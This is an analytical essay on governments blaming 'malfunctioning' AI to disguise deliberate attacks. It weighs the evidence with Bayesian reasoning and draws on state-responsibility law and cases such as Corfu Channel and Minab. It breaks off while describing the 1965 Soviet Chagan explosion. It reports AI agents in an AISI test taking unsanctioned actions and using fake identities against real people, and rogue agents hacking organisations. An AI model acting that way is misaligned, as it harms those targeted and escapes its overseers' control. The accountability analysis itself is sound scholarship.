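# Claims that the AI acted on its own as cover for deliberate state violations

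## The malfunction claim and how its truth can be weighed

A malfunction claim is a state's claim that its AI, or some other automated system, committed a harmful act without orders. The claim matters most after a crossing, an act that breaks a limit states have agreed on or declared. Some malfunction claims will be true, because AI systems do sometimes break into computers that nobody told them to touch. But a government that wanted the act can make the same claim, and the victim may be unable to disprove it. A disguised decision is a crossing that a government chose and then presented as a malfunction. The government wants plausible deniability, meaning it can deny responsibility because the proof against it is incomplete.

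### An invented incident

Suppose two neighbouring states have publicly promised never to attack each other's civilian infrastructure. One night the cranes, gates and customs computers at a port in one of them stop working, and ships wait offshore for four days. Investigators trace the intrusion to servers that the other state's military cyber unit rents. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, carried out the whole operation from there. The next morning, the accused government replies that the agent was on a training exercise, that nobody told it to touch the port, and that it regrets the damage.

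The port is fictional, but *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) already raises the worry behind it. The paper argues that agents of this kind are a danger in their own right, and observes that most research on catastrophe from military AI has concerned strategic weapons, such as nuclear ones.

Four explanations fit the facts. It may have been a real accident, in which the unit tested the agent properly and restricted it as well as anyone knew how, but the agent still found a way from the practice network to the real port. It may have been carelessness, if a technician pasted the wrong address range into the agent's instructions and nobody checked. The unit's commanders may have knowingly tolerated a risk, sending the agent out even though it had strayed in earlier exercises, because a stray hit would land on a rival. Or somebody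 may have ordered the attack.

Misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the aims of those who built or deployed it, does not correspond neatly to these four explanations. The wrong address range can occur without misalignment, and an agent that strays is misaligned whether or not its commanders expected it to stray. Misalignment is a fact about the machine, but the explanations differ mainly in what people knew and did, which is much harder to see from the outside.

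How readily a victim should suspect carelessness depends on whether accidents with dangerous technology can be prevented. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, sets out two long-standing theories. High reliability theory holds that good organisation can prevent accidents even with very hazardous machinery, so an accident is a sign that somebody failed. Normal accidents theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part passes straight to the next. UNIDIR leans towards the second theory for autonomous weapons, partly because even the operators of a trained neural network do not fully understand what it has learned. If that theory is right, an accident alone is poor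 evidence of carelessness, and an accused government can say so with some justification.

The same paper gives reasons to expect militaries to tolerate considerable risk, because safety competes with their other aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to a link that lets an operator monitor a system and shut it down, and will not want machines so predictable that an enemy can counter them. Both preferences have respectable military reasons, but they also make a stray attack more likely and leave less evidence for reconstructing it.

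A state may also have ordered an operation without ordering everything that followed from it. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for UNIDIR, Puscas distinguishes intended escalation from accidental escalation, which comes from a misstep or the wrong use of a weapon, and from inadvertent escalation, in which a state intends the act but not its effect on the other side. For example, the accused state might have sent its agent into the port's network only to copy shipping records and caused a shutdown it didn't want. Puscas warns that intended and unintended escalation can overlap. She also notes that an AI system may act very differently from how a commander would have, even when it hasn't malfunctioned, so what a state calls a malfunction may not be one in the strict sense.

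### Three senses of attribution

Attribution, which means establishing who is behind an act, can be technical, legal or political. Technical attribution identifies the machines and the people who ran them. Legal attribution determines whether the act counts as the state's own. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame someone publicly. A government may do so with less proof than a court would require, or choose not to even when its proof exceeds that standard.

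Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, recounts a case in which the technical, legal and political parts of attribution are easy to tell apart. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind a scanning platform and a relay for disguising traffic. The FBI traced both to a group of contractors, which was the technical part. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army, and whether work for such a client counts as an act of China is a legal question. The department then took the political step of publicly describing the platforms' users as state-sponsored hackers. China's foreign ministry rejected the whole statement a day later as lacking factual evidence, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

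That same month, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July, as Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reported. The ministry did not name the source of the attack. The Israeli firm that analysed it could not determine which AI model the hackers had used, Lee writes.

A state that claims its AI malfunctioned accepts the technical attribution, which a state making a flat denial would dispute. It admits that the servers and the agent were its own. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone intended what the agent did, and traces on a server are poor evidence of intent.

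### Whether any government has made the claim

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have said publicly that its own AI attacked another state unprompted. This is only weak evidence that none has made the claim, because a government could have made it in private or in a language that English-speaking reporters do not follow.

Accused governments have so far responded more simply, China with denial and Russia with silence. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that China was "highly likely" to make frequent use of AI for hacking by 2028, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the warning an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system killed three people near a petrol station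 in Zaporizhzhia. These were the first civilian deaths of that kind that Ukraine has documented, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Seven weeks later, the Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the strike, Gizmodo reported.

After an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, former military officials blamed humans rather than AI, Military Times reported. They pointed to outdated data that people had entered into the Pentagon's targeting platform.

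Denial and silence understandably come first, because both keep the technical attribution in doubt, while a malfunction claim concedes it. The claim should therefore appeal to states mainly when the technical evidence is too strong to deny, as it is at the invented port.

Some governments have acknowledged in writing that militaries could lose control of AI. Puscas quotes a Russian document of March 2023, written for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, that lists loss of control through technical failure or hacking among the risks of military AI. This is an ordinary safety statement and no sign of bad faith, but a government could find it useful to cite after an attack. The mention of hacking would let the government blame an unknown third party as well as the machine.

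The nearest real case is one that a state body reported about itself. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents under test at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government agency, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) said the models "acted on their own". No other state was a target, and AISI found no resulting harm, so the incident falls far short of a state violation. But it shows that even a frank account of an AI incident may not fit any one of the four explanations. Nobody ordered the behaviour, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models, and it concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The incident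 therefore combined accident, carelessness and tolerated risk. Despite AISI's frankness, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The worry that states would exploit such incidents is about a decade old. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, an article that seems to date from 2016, reports a talk by Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York. Asaro argued that AI threatens international law because it leaves states "able to blame systems for malfunctioning instead of taking responsibility for their decisions". He was speaking about battlefield weapons, where the accountability gap was already a familiar complaint. The gap arises when a machine does harm and no person can fairly be held to answer for it. "You don't really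 have liability in war," Asaro said. He explained that an army can sue the supplier of a bad product, but the person it wrongly targeted has no real recourse.

Asaro also argued that commanders feel less responsible for what systems do as those systems become less predictable. So an official might sincerely blame the machine even after accepting the risk that it would malfunction. Asaro proposed requiring commanders to demonstrate full control of a system before using it in war. A state that had done so would find it harder to claim a malfunction afterwards, which may be one reason for states to resist the proposal.

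### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A victim that cannot read the accused government's files has to work with probabilities. It needs two quantities. The base rate is how common genuine accidents are among incidents of the same kind. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, joins them:

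odds of an order after the evidence = odds of an order before it × likelihood ratio

For now, "accident" means anything that nobody ordered, which keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose the port went dark two days after a trade quarrel between the neighbours, and the victim's analysts judge that timing to be three times as likely if the outage was ordered as if it was an accident. If 5% of such incidents are accidents, the odds of an order start at 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Multiplying by three gives 57 to 1, a probability of 98%. If half of such incidents are accidents, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 3 to 1, a probability of only 75%.

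Suppose the victim will retaliate only if it is more than 90% sure the attack was deliberate. Given the same evidence about the port, it will retaliate if accidents are rare but not if they are common. Other people's real accidents therefore make false claims of malfunction easier to believe, without the accused state having to forge anything.

| Share of such incidents that are accidents | Probability of an order, given evidence with a ratio of 3 | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
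|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | about 0.5 (the base rate alone is enough) |
| 25% | 90% | 3 |
| 50% | 75% | 9 |
| 75% | 50% | 27 |

The right-hand column shows that if three quarters of incidents are accidents, rather than one quarter, the victim needs evidence nine times as strong to conclude that an incident was deliberate. A guilty government only has to keep the victim's confidence in its guilt at 90% or below; it doesn't have to convince anyone that it is innocent.

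Grouping all unordered incidents together also hides the risks that a government knowingly tolerated. Suppose that of 100 incidents, 50 are orders, 20 are tolerated risks and 30 are honest accidents or carelessness, and that the evidence is three times as likely under an order as under any of the other explanations. The probability of an order is then 75%, as before, but the probability that the government either ordered the attack or knowingly let it happen is 85%. A victim therefore has a stronger case if it would hold the government to account for both than if it sets out to prove an order.

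Nobody can say with confidence what the real base rate is. Genuine accidents do occur. Technology companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had gone rogue and hacked other organisations, according to PBS News' *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Governments can be targets too, judging by Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026). But deliberate hacking is also very common. Taiwan's National Security Bureau alone logged 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, according to Lee.

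Accidents are a very small share of that total. But "incidents of the same kind" could mean a much narrower class, such as attacks by a military unit's own agent, during an exercise, on a target with no obvious value. Accidents might make up a large share of those. The accused will argue for the narrow class and the victim for the wide one, and there is no way to decide between them by arithmetic.

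AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, about 8%. That figure covers one exercise with the filters off, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. A victim needs a different figure, the share of harmful incidents that nobody ordered. Calculating it would also require a count of the ordered incidents, which states keep secret. Companies and test agencies have begun to publish their accidents, but no government publishes its disguised decisions, so the public record probably overstates the share of accidents among attacks on states.

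The base rate can also change once victims use it to judge claims. If victims start to accept malfunction claims, governments will have a reason to order more attacks and blame them on malfunctions, and the share of true claims will fall. A victim that relies on last year's figure would then be too trusting.

### Why the bare claim proves nothing

The accused government's statement is also evidence, so it has a likelihood ratio too. A government whose agent really had acted on its own would very probably say so once the victim had traced the servers, but so would a government that had given the order and wanted to hide it. If innocent governments in this position make the claim 90 times in 100 and guilty ones 80 times, a victim that began with a 50% estimate that the government gave the order would lower it only to 47%. If guilty governments always made the claim, the estimate would instead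 rise to 53%.

Other evidence that the accused can easily forge also has a likelihood ratio close to one. The ratio moves away from one only if the evidence turns up more often under one explanation than under the other, and easy forgery makes the two frequencies similar. A real accident might well leave behind activity logs from the cyber unit's own servers, a written rule against touching ports, and a string of shocked internal emails, but a competent cover-up could produce all of these within a week. More evidence of this kind does not help much, because likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and ten documents from one office that may be forging them are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

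Punishing somebody is weak evidence that a malfunction claim is true, because a government loses little by dismissing a technician. UNIDIR warned that the designers and operators of autonomous weapons could become "designated scapegoats" for systems that they cannot reasonably understand.

Proof that no human guided the attack has a similar weakness as evidence of a malfunction. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports on an operation that people launched and an AI system then carried out. As ordered attacks become automated, full automation stops being evidence of an accident.

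Some evidence that looks damning is weak because innocent parties produce it too. Organisations can give changing or false accounts of genuine accidents. UNIDIR's paper lists denial of responsibility, faulty reporting and the rewriting of history among the things that keep organisations from learning from them. Missing records are also ambiguous. After American raids on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a US military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning, Airwars reported. If that is true, a state may be unable to document an accident even when it wants to.

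Evidence deserves more weight when it would be hard to fake or when faking it would harm whoever produced it. AISI's report is more credible than a bare statement because it includes failings that the institute had reason to leave out. Evidence that the accused never controlled is stronger still. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone, with its object-recognition software unencrypted and readable. Russia did not hand over the computer and could not edit the software afterwards. The software showed that the drone could pick out a target by itself, but not that it had gone to Zaporizhzhia by itself. The Insider reported that Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had directed the drone towards a specific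 place. A Russian claim that the strike was a malfunction would have had to account for those operators.

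## Who is responsible in law when a state's autonomous system errs

A government that makes a malfunction claim admits that the machine was its own, which has legal consequences whether or not anyone gave an order. Lawyers and philosophers have debated those consequences for nearly twenty years, mostly in relation to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement once switched on. Much of the debate is about which person to punish. The law of state responsibility is more useful for a malfunction claim, since it determines when an act counts as a state's own and what the state then owes.

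### The accountability gap

The best-known statement of the problem is the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should face trial when there is no pilot.

The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft would sometimes attack the wrong target, in which case the military accepted the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also do things that its programmers could not predict or control. The commander who sent the aircraft is a more natural person to hold responsible, but the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less his orders determine what it does, and Sparrow thought it unfair to punish him for choices he did not make. Punishing the machine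 makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

*Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion through criminal and civil law. A crime requires a state of mind as well as an act, and a machine has no intentions. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is directly guilty of a crime, but one who didn't foresee the killing usually is not. Prosecutors could then try command responsibility, which makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that he knew or had reason to know about.

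The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines badly. It requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. A commander may also be unable to stop a weapon that acts faster than he can or has lost contact with him. It is also unclear what he ought to have known. Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's unlawful attack would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same programming.

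The case law on knowledge is not much help to prosecutors, as Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, point out. In the *Blaškić* case, the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that awareness of just any risk, however low, was not enough to convict a superior. The treaty behind the International Criminal Court is broader, and covers military commanders who "should have known". But an autonomous system working at machine speed may generate no warning before it does the harm. The authorisation may also come long before the attack, which lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system specifically did. (He can widen that distance by keeping his orders vague.)

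Human Rights Watch examined manufacturers' liability under American law because the United States is generally friendly to lawsuits. Even there, a contractor is immune if it built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Without that immunity, victims would still have to prove a defect, and civilian deaths alone do not prove one. Human Rights Watch considered a scheme that would compensate victims without proof of fault, but rejected it as a way to close the accountability gap because it would punish nobody. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

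The responsibility gap concerns people who are genuinely blameless, or at least not guilty of a crime. It gives no legal protection to a commander who ordered an attack and then blamed the machine, because he had the intent that the crime requires. But it does give him a plausible story, if he can make his case look like the one Sparrow describes. Human Rights Watch noted that operators and programmers could each blame the other, and thought that judges who know little about robotics might hesitate to question a commander's claim that nobody could have foreseen the machine's behaviour.

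### Responsibility without a guilty person

The usual reply to the accountability gap is that a state can be responsible even if nobody who works for it is guilty. Human Rights Watch accepts this and says that assigning responsibility to the state that used the weapon would be relatively easy, but objects that this leaves the individual offender unpunished.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law, set out the general rules in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary law, which binds all states. They make a state responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

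*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI report by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), describes state responsibility as collective. This suits military technology, because many people carry out a state's obligations at many stages, possibly without any one of them doing anything very wrong. The general rules do not require anyone to be at fault. A responsible state must stop the wrongful act if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition where circumstances require, and make full reparation for the injury.

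Fault can still matter if the particular rule that the state broke requires it. Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), quotes the commission's position that, unless the rule itself requires a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". His example is a cyber operation that violates another state's sovereignty, for which intent is irrelevant. At the invented port, this would defeat the accused government's main argument, because it could prove that nobody told the agent to touch the cranes and still be responsible for stopping them. But lawyers disagree about how serious a cyber operation must be to violate sovereignty, so the government would probably argue that this one was not serious enough.

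Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, because a commander always has to authorise the weapon's use. She mentions a few scholars who disagree, holding that the conduct of a fully autonomous machine cannot be attributed to a state that does not directly and effectively control it. If armies ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation, Pacholska would treat them much like organs of the state, as the law treats soldiers, so the state would be responsible under either of her approaches.

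### Two sunken warships

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, analyzes a hypothetical case that closely resembles a malfunction claim. State A builds a fleet of armed autonomous underwater vehicles that stay at sea indefinitely and fire missiles at the source of any actual or imminent attack on the country. Its military tests them during development and again under realistic conditions. Two of State B's warships then cross State A's territorial sea, exercising the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to sail through coastal waters as long as they do no harm there. The vehicles misidentify the ships as an imminent threat and sink both.

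The cause might be poor training data, weak tests, an oversensitive threat detector or an unsuitable patrol area. Deeks also says the developers may never identify it. So an honest State A might be no more able to explain the sinking than a dishonest one.

Attribution is the easy step because Article 4 treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own, and a navy is plainly an organ. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Haataja illustrates the rule with the *Caire* case of 1929, in which Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a Frenchman in Mexico City, took him to their barracks and killed him. Mexico was responsible even if the soldiers had acted against orders, because they wore uniform and used their barracks.

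Haataja thinks the test under Article 7 is whether an official used the vehicles with apparent state authority, not whether the vehicles disobeyed. The vehicles are tools, so the test is the same even if they behaved in ways that nobody predicted. State A therefore cannot escape responsibility by saying that its vehicles went beyond their programming, and it usually cannot do so by blaming a rogue officer either. The exception is an officer who used the system for purely private ends, but a victim who saw a known military system at work would have little reason to believe that.

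Some writers instead apply Article 8, which covers private groups that act under a state's instructions, direction or control. Malik and colleagues argue that this makes the victim's case needlessly hard. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for such a group's violations only if it had "effective control" over the operation in question. Financing and equipping the group, selecting its targets and planning its operation as a whole were not enough. That test does not apply to a state's own navy, but it could matter a great deal if the vehicles, or a hacking agent, belonged to a private contractor. A government that expects to need an excuse therefore has a legal reason to use a contractor.

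The next step is to identify the rule State A broke. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and the only exception that could help State A is self-defence. State B was not attacking, so State A must argue that mistakenly identifying an attack can be enough to justify self-defence, even if a machine made the mistake.

### Three standards of care

Whether that argument works depends on the standard of care, the effort a state must make to obey a rule before the law excuses an honest mistake. Deeks found surprisingly little law on the subject. Neither the Charter nor the commission's articles specify a standard for mistaken self-defence.

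One possibility is strict liability, under which a mistaken attack is unlawful however careful the state was. The Charter gives this some support, since it recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which suggests that an armed attack must actually have occurred.

States' past statements give some support to a more lenient standard. After the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down in 1988, the United States suggested that such a factual mistake might not make a state legally responsible. Deeks reports that a range of other states, including Britain, France, Japan and Brazil, seemed to agree. She tentatively concludes that states are most likely to accept a standard of good faith and "objective reasonableness". A court would ask whether State A honestly believed that its vehicles would fire only when they lawfully could,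 and whether a reasonable state in its position would have believed the same. To meet this standard, State A would need good training data, robust tests and a thorough legal review of the weapon.

Deeks would like states to demand more before they deploy a system. They should require very high confidence in its performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it, and run it against a rival system from another part of their own forces or an ally. She suspects that some states would already consider these checks part of acting reasonably. If states do not, she proposes a higher standard of "abundance of caution" that would include the checks.

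| Standard of care | Outcome for State A | What a malfunction claim gains |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | It broke the law | Nothing |
| Objective reasonableness | It may have done nothing unlawful, if its training and testing were reasonable | Possibly a complete excuse |
| Abundance of caution | It probably broke the law, because the extra checks should have caught the error | Very little |

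Even under the middle standard, State A might owe State B money for the ships, though lawyers dispute this. Deeks also expects a reasonable state to switch the vehicles off after the sinking and retest them thoroughly. A government that left them on patrol would weaken its own account of the sinking.

If State A's admiral had secretly ordered the sinking, it would be unlawful under all three standards, so the choice of standard would affect only what State A could gain by lying about it. Under strict liability, the lie would not change the legal result and could at most soften the political response. Under objective reasonableness, it could lead to an illegal attack being treated as a lawful accident. This is a strong argument for strict liability, at least where victims cannot check State A's account. The argument against strict liability is that State A gets no legal credit for testing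 its vehicles carefully, although careful testing would still make it less likely to sink ships by mistake. How much either rule would change what governments do also depends on the penalties.

Objective reasonableness also directs attention to how well State A tested its vehicles, but a government can test a weapon thoroughly and then order it to fire. The test records would still be genuine. They are the evidence that helps State A most in law, yet they ought to make State B more suspicious, because good testing makes a malfunction less likely. If better testing made such an error ten times rarer and left the chance of a secret order unchanged, the odds that the two warships were sunk on orders rather than by mistake would be ten times higher.

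### Force majeure

A state that has broken a rule can plead one of a few excuses, and the most obvious one for a malfunction is force majeure. According to Albader of Kuwait International Law School, Article 23 of the commission's articles requires that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made it materially impossible for the state to meet its obligation. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or together with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk of that situation.

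Earlier cases suggest that states can rarely excuse accidents with weapons as force majeure, meaning an event beyond their control. In 1906, officers at firing practice on a French warship accidentally killed an American aboard a passing American vessel. France was held to have been careless and paid reparation. The excuse has worked when the cause was external. In one case, Greece had requisitioned a lighthouse that enemy forces then destroyed, and an arbitral tribunal refused France's claim for its restoration.

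Albader argues that force majeure can never excuse an autonomous weapon's mistakes. She writes that malfunctions are foreseeable, citing a semi-autonomous weapon that killed and wounded South African soldiers in 2007, and that they are not beyond the control of a state that chose to deploy the weapon. Even if a plea overcame these objections, it would fail under the second exception, assumption of risk, because a state that deploys such a weapon knows that it may malfunction or be hacked. Albader compares this with the treaty on damage from space objects, which makes a launching state absolutely liable for harm on the ground.

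The comparison is weaker than it looks because launching states accepted that liability in a treaty, and no treaty does the same for autonomous weapons. Albader has to rely on the commission's commentary, which allows a state to assume a risk "by clear implication". She also calls for a new framework to make clear that states bear these risks, which suggests that the law does not yet settle the matter. But her conclusion is probably right for most malfunctions. Deeks leans the same way in a related scenario, in which two states' underwater vehicles provoke each other into an exchange of fire that neither navy planned. Deeks thinks that this might have counted as force majeure in 2015, when such vehicles were rare, but that by now both states should have foreseen it.

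A claim that somebody hacked the system is harder to dismiss. In another of Deeks's scenarios, State B secretly corrupts State A's vehicles, which then fire on a cruise ship and a naval base belonging to State C. Deeks thinks some lawyers would accept a force majeure defense if State A had reasonable security and the tampering happened after it had tested the vehicles. Others would reply that anyone who deploys such systems should expect tampering.

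Ruling out force majeure would not be enough to defeat malfunction claims, because a state needs an excuse only if it has broken a rule. Under a standard of objective reasonableness, State A has broken no rule if it took reasonable care, so the question of who assumed the risk does not arise. The standard of care therefore matters more to the victim than the excuse does.

### Who has to prove what

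State B cannot inspect State A's training data or test results, and it probably cannot recover the vehicles. Deeks argues that State A should therefore bear the burden of showing that its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. In the hacking scenario, she says State A would also need to contact State C immediately after the strikes and might have to give it access to forensic information about how the vehicles operated and how somebody had corrupted them. She is describing what the law ought to require as much as what it does require, and she acknowledges that international law has no standard approach to the burden of proof.

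Bo and colleagues note that digital logs and audits of autonomous systems may help investigators trace an act to particular people, though the opacity of AI models makes this harder. Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would include the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. A dated notice held by a committee would be harder to rewrite after an attack than a record kept by the unit itself, although it would contain only what the government chose to disclose. Of the six national oversight bodies that Malik and colleagues examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today.

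The leading judgment on evidence held by only one side is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Britain sued Albania over the explosions of 22 October 1946, when the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead. Three weeks later, its minesweepers found a newly laid field of 22 mines in the same channel. Albania said it had neither laid the mines nor known about them.

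Britain's main theory was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its chief witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships shortly beforehand. The court found this insufficient for such a serious charge against a state, and never determined who laid the mines.

The court then considered whether Albania had known about the mines. It held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof. Deeks's proposal goes further on this point than the court did for Britain. But the court also held that a state in Albania's position may have to explain itself and cannot simply plead ignorance. Because the victim often cannot obtain direct proof, the court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still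 had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

Some of the evidence that Albania knew about the mines came from its own behaviour. It had fired in the direction of British cruisers in May 1946 and had kept a close watch on the channel at least from then on. When Britain swept the mines, Albania protested loudly about the sweep but not the mines, although a foreign minefield in its waters would have been a very serious violation of its sovereignty. It also opened no inquiry, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission.

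The court also relied on an experiment by its naval experts. They calculated that the minelayers must have spent at least two hours in the area, and the nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the coast. In January 1949 they sent a small, blacked-out motor ship through the area on a moonless night. Observers at a monastery that had served as a lookout post heard the engine 1,800 metres away and saw the ship clearly. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A lookout had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and the court held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, for failing to warn them.

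Britain thus won without proving who had attacked it. The victim at the invented port could try a similar argument. It may be impossible to prove that the cyber unit ordered the attack, but the port was down for four days. If the unit could see its agent at work on the first night and neither stopped it nor warned anybody, a malfunction claim would not excuse what followed. A modern counterpart to the experts' night trial is the replay, in which investigators run the same model again in a reconstruction of the incident and change one condition at a time. Unlike the night trial, a replay requires access to the model.

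Judge Zoričić, who dissented, doubted that much could be inferred from a government's conduct. He wrote that Albania's government was new and had no experience of international practice, and that nobody knew what the weather had been when the minelayers came. A cyber unit that mishandles its first runaway agent could make a similar argument.

Other parts of the judgment are less encouraging for victims. Albania argued that the ships' passage had not been innocent, so the court asked Britain for the naval orders behind it. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. A state that withholds its agent's logs as military secrets could cite this part of the judgment.

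Britain had also swept the mines against Albania's express wishes, partly to secure them as evidence before anyone could remove them. The court unanimously held that this violated Albanian sovereignty, and warned that a right to seize evidence by force would in practice belong to the most powerful states. By analogy, a victim that breaks into the accused state's servers to copy the logs might itself commit a wrong. But the court treated its declaration that the sweep was unlawful as sufficient satisfaction for Albania, and it still relied on evidence of the minefield that the sweep had uncovered.

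### The school at Minab

The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, raised the question of a machine's role in a real attack. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the toll at about 120 children. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

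The most relevant rule in armed conflict is the principle of distinction, which forbids armies to make civilians the object of an attack. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks it. Some read the rule as purely objective, so that the error is no defence. Others think it covers only attacks meant to hit civilians, and Pacholska finds modest support for this view in case law and state practice. On the second reading, a state could benefit from blaming the machine, because doing so denies the intent.

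It would not excuse a state from its separate duty to take all feasible precautions, including checking the target. Pacholska points to the 2015 American air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Lawyers commonly treat an unintended attack of that kind as a breach of both rules when it results from a failure to take precautions.

The US government does not appear to have publicly blamed the AI system for the Minab strike. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Over-reliance is a criticism of the software's users, as were the former officials' remarks about old data. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive,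 Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

Blaming Maven probably would not have helped the government much legally. American commanders chose to use the system and remained responsible for checking its targets, so a software error would have raised the question of why nobody caught it. By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

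## The Soviet crater explosion of 1965 and the test ban treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited underground nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a state's own territory, a rule that a state could break by accident. Seventeen months after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union set off an underground explosion whose debris reached Japan, and American officials had to decide whether this was an accident or a deliberate breach.

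### The debris rule

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal because the parties could not agree on how to verify a ban. In a history of its own work, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) explains that American officials did not think seismic signals alone could always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. They wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and proposed seven visits a year. The Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three.

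The treaty did put one condition on underground tests, forbidding any explosion that "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state conducting it. According to PNND, a disarmament network of legislators, the condition also applies to peaceful explosions because they are hard to tell from weapons tests.

Other countries can check compliance with this rule from outside, for instance by flying aircraft with air filters downwind of the test site. The rule concerns only the result and makes no exception for accidents, so it resembles the strict liability that some lawyers favour for mistaken attacks. A state breaks it whether a buried test leaks through an unexpected crack or the state deliberately blasts through the ground above it, and the two cases look much the same from abroad.

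### The explosion and the Soviet answer

On 15 January 1965, Soviet engineers exploded a device of about 140 kilotons under the bed of the Chagan river, at the edge of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. They wanted a crater that could serve as a reservoir, and the explosion made one about 400 metres wide and 100 metres deep. The United States had a similar programme, Plowshare, whose supporters hoped to dig a new canal across Central America with nuclear explosives.

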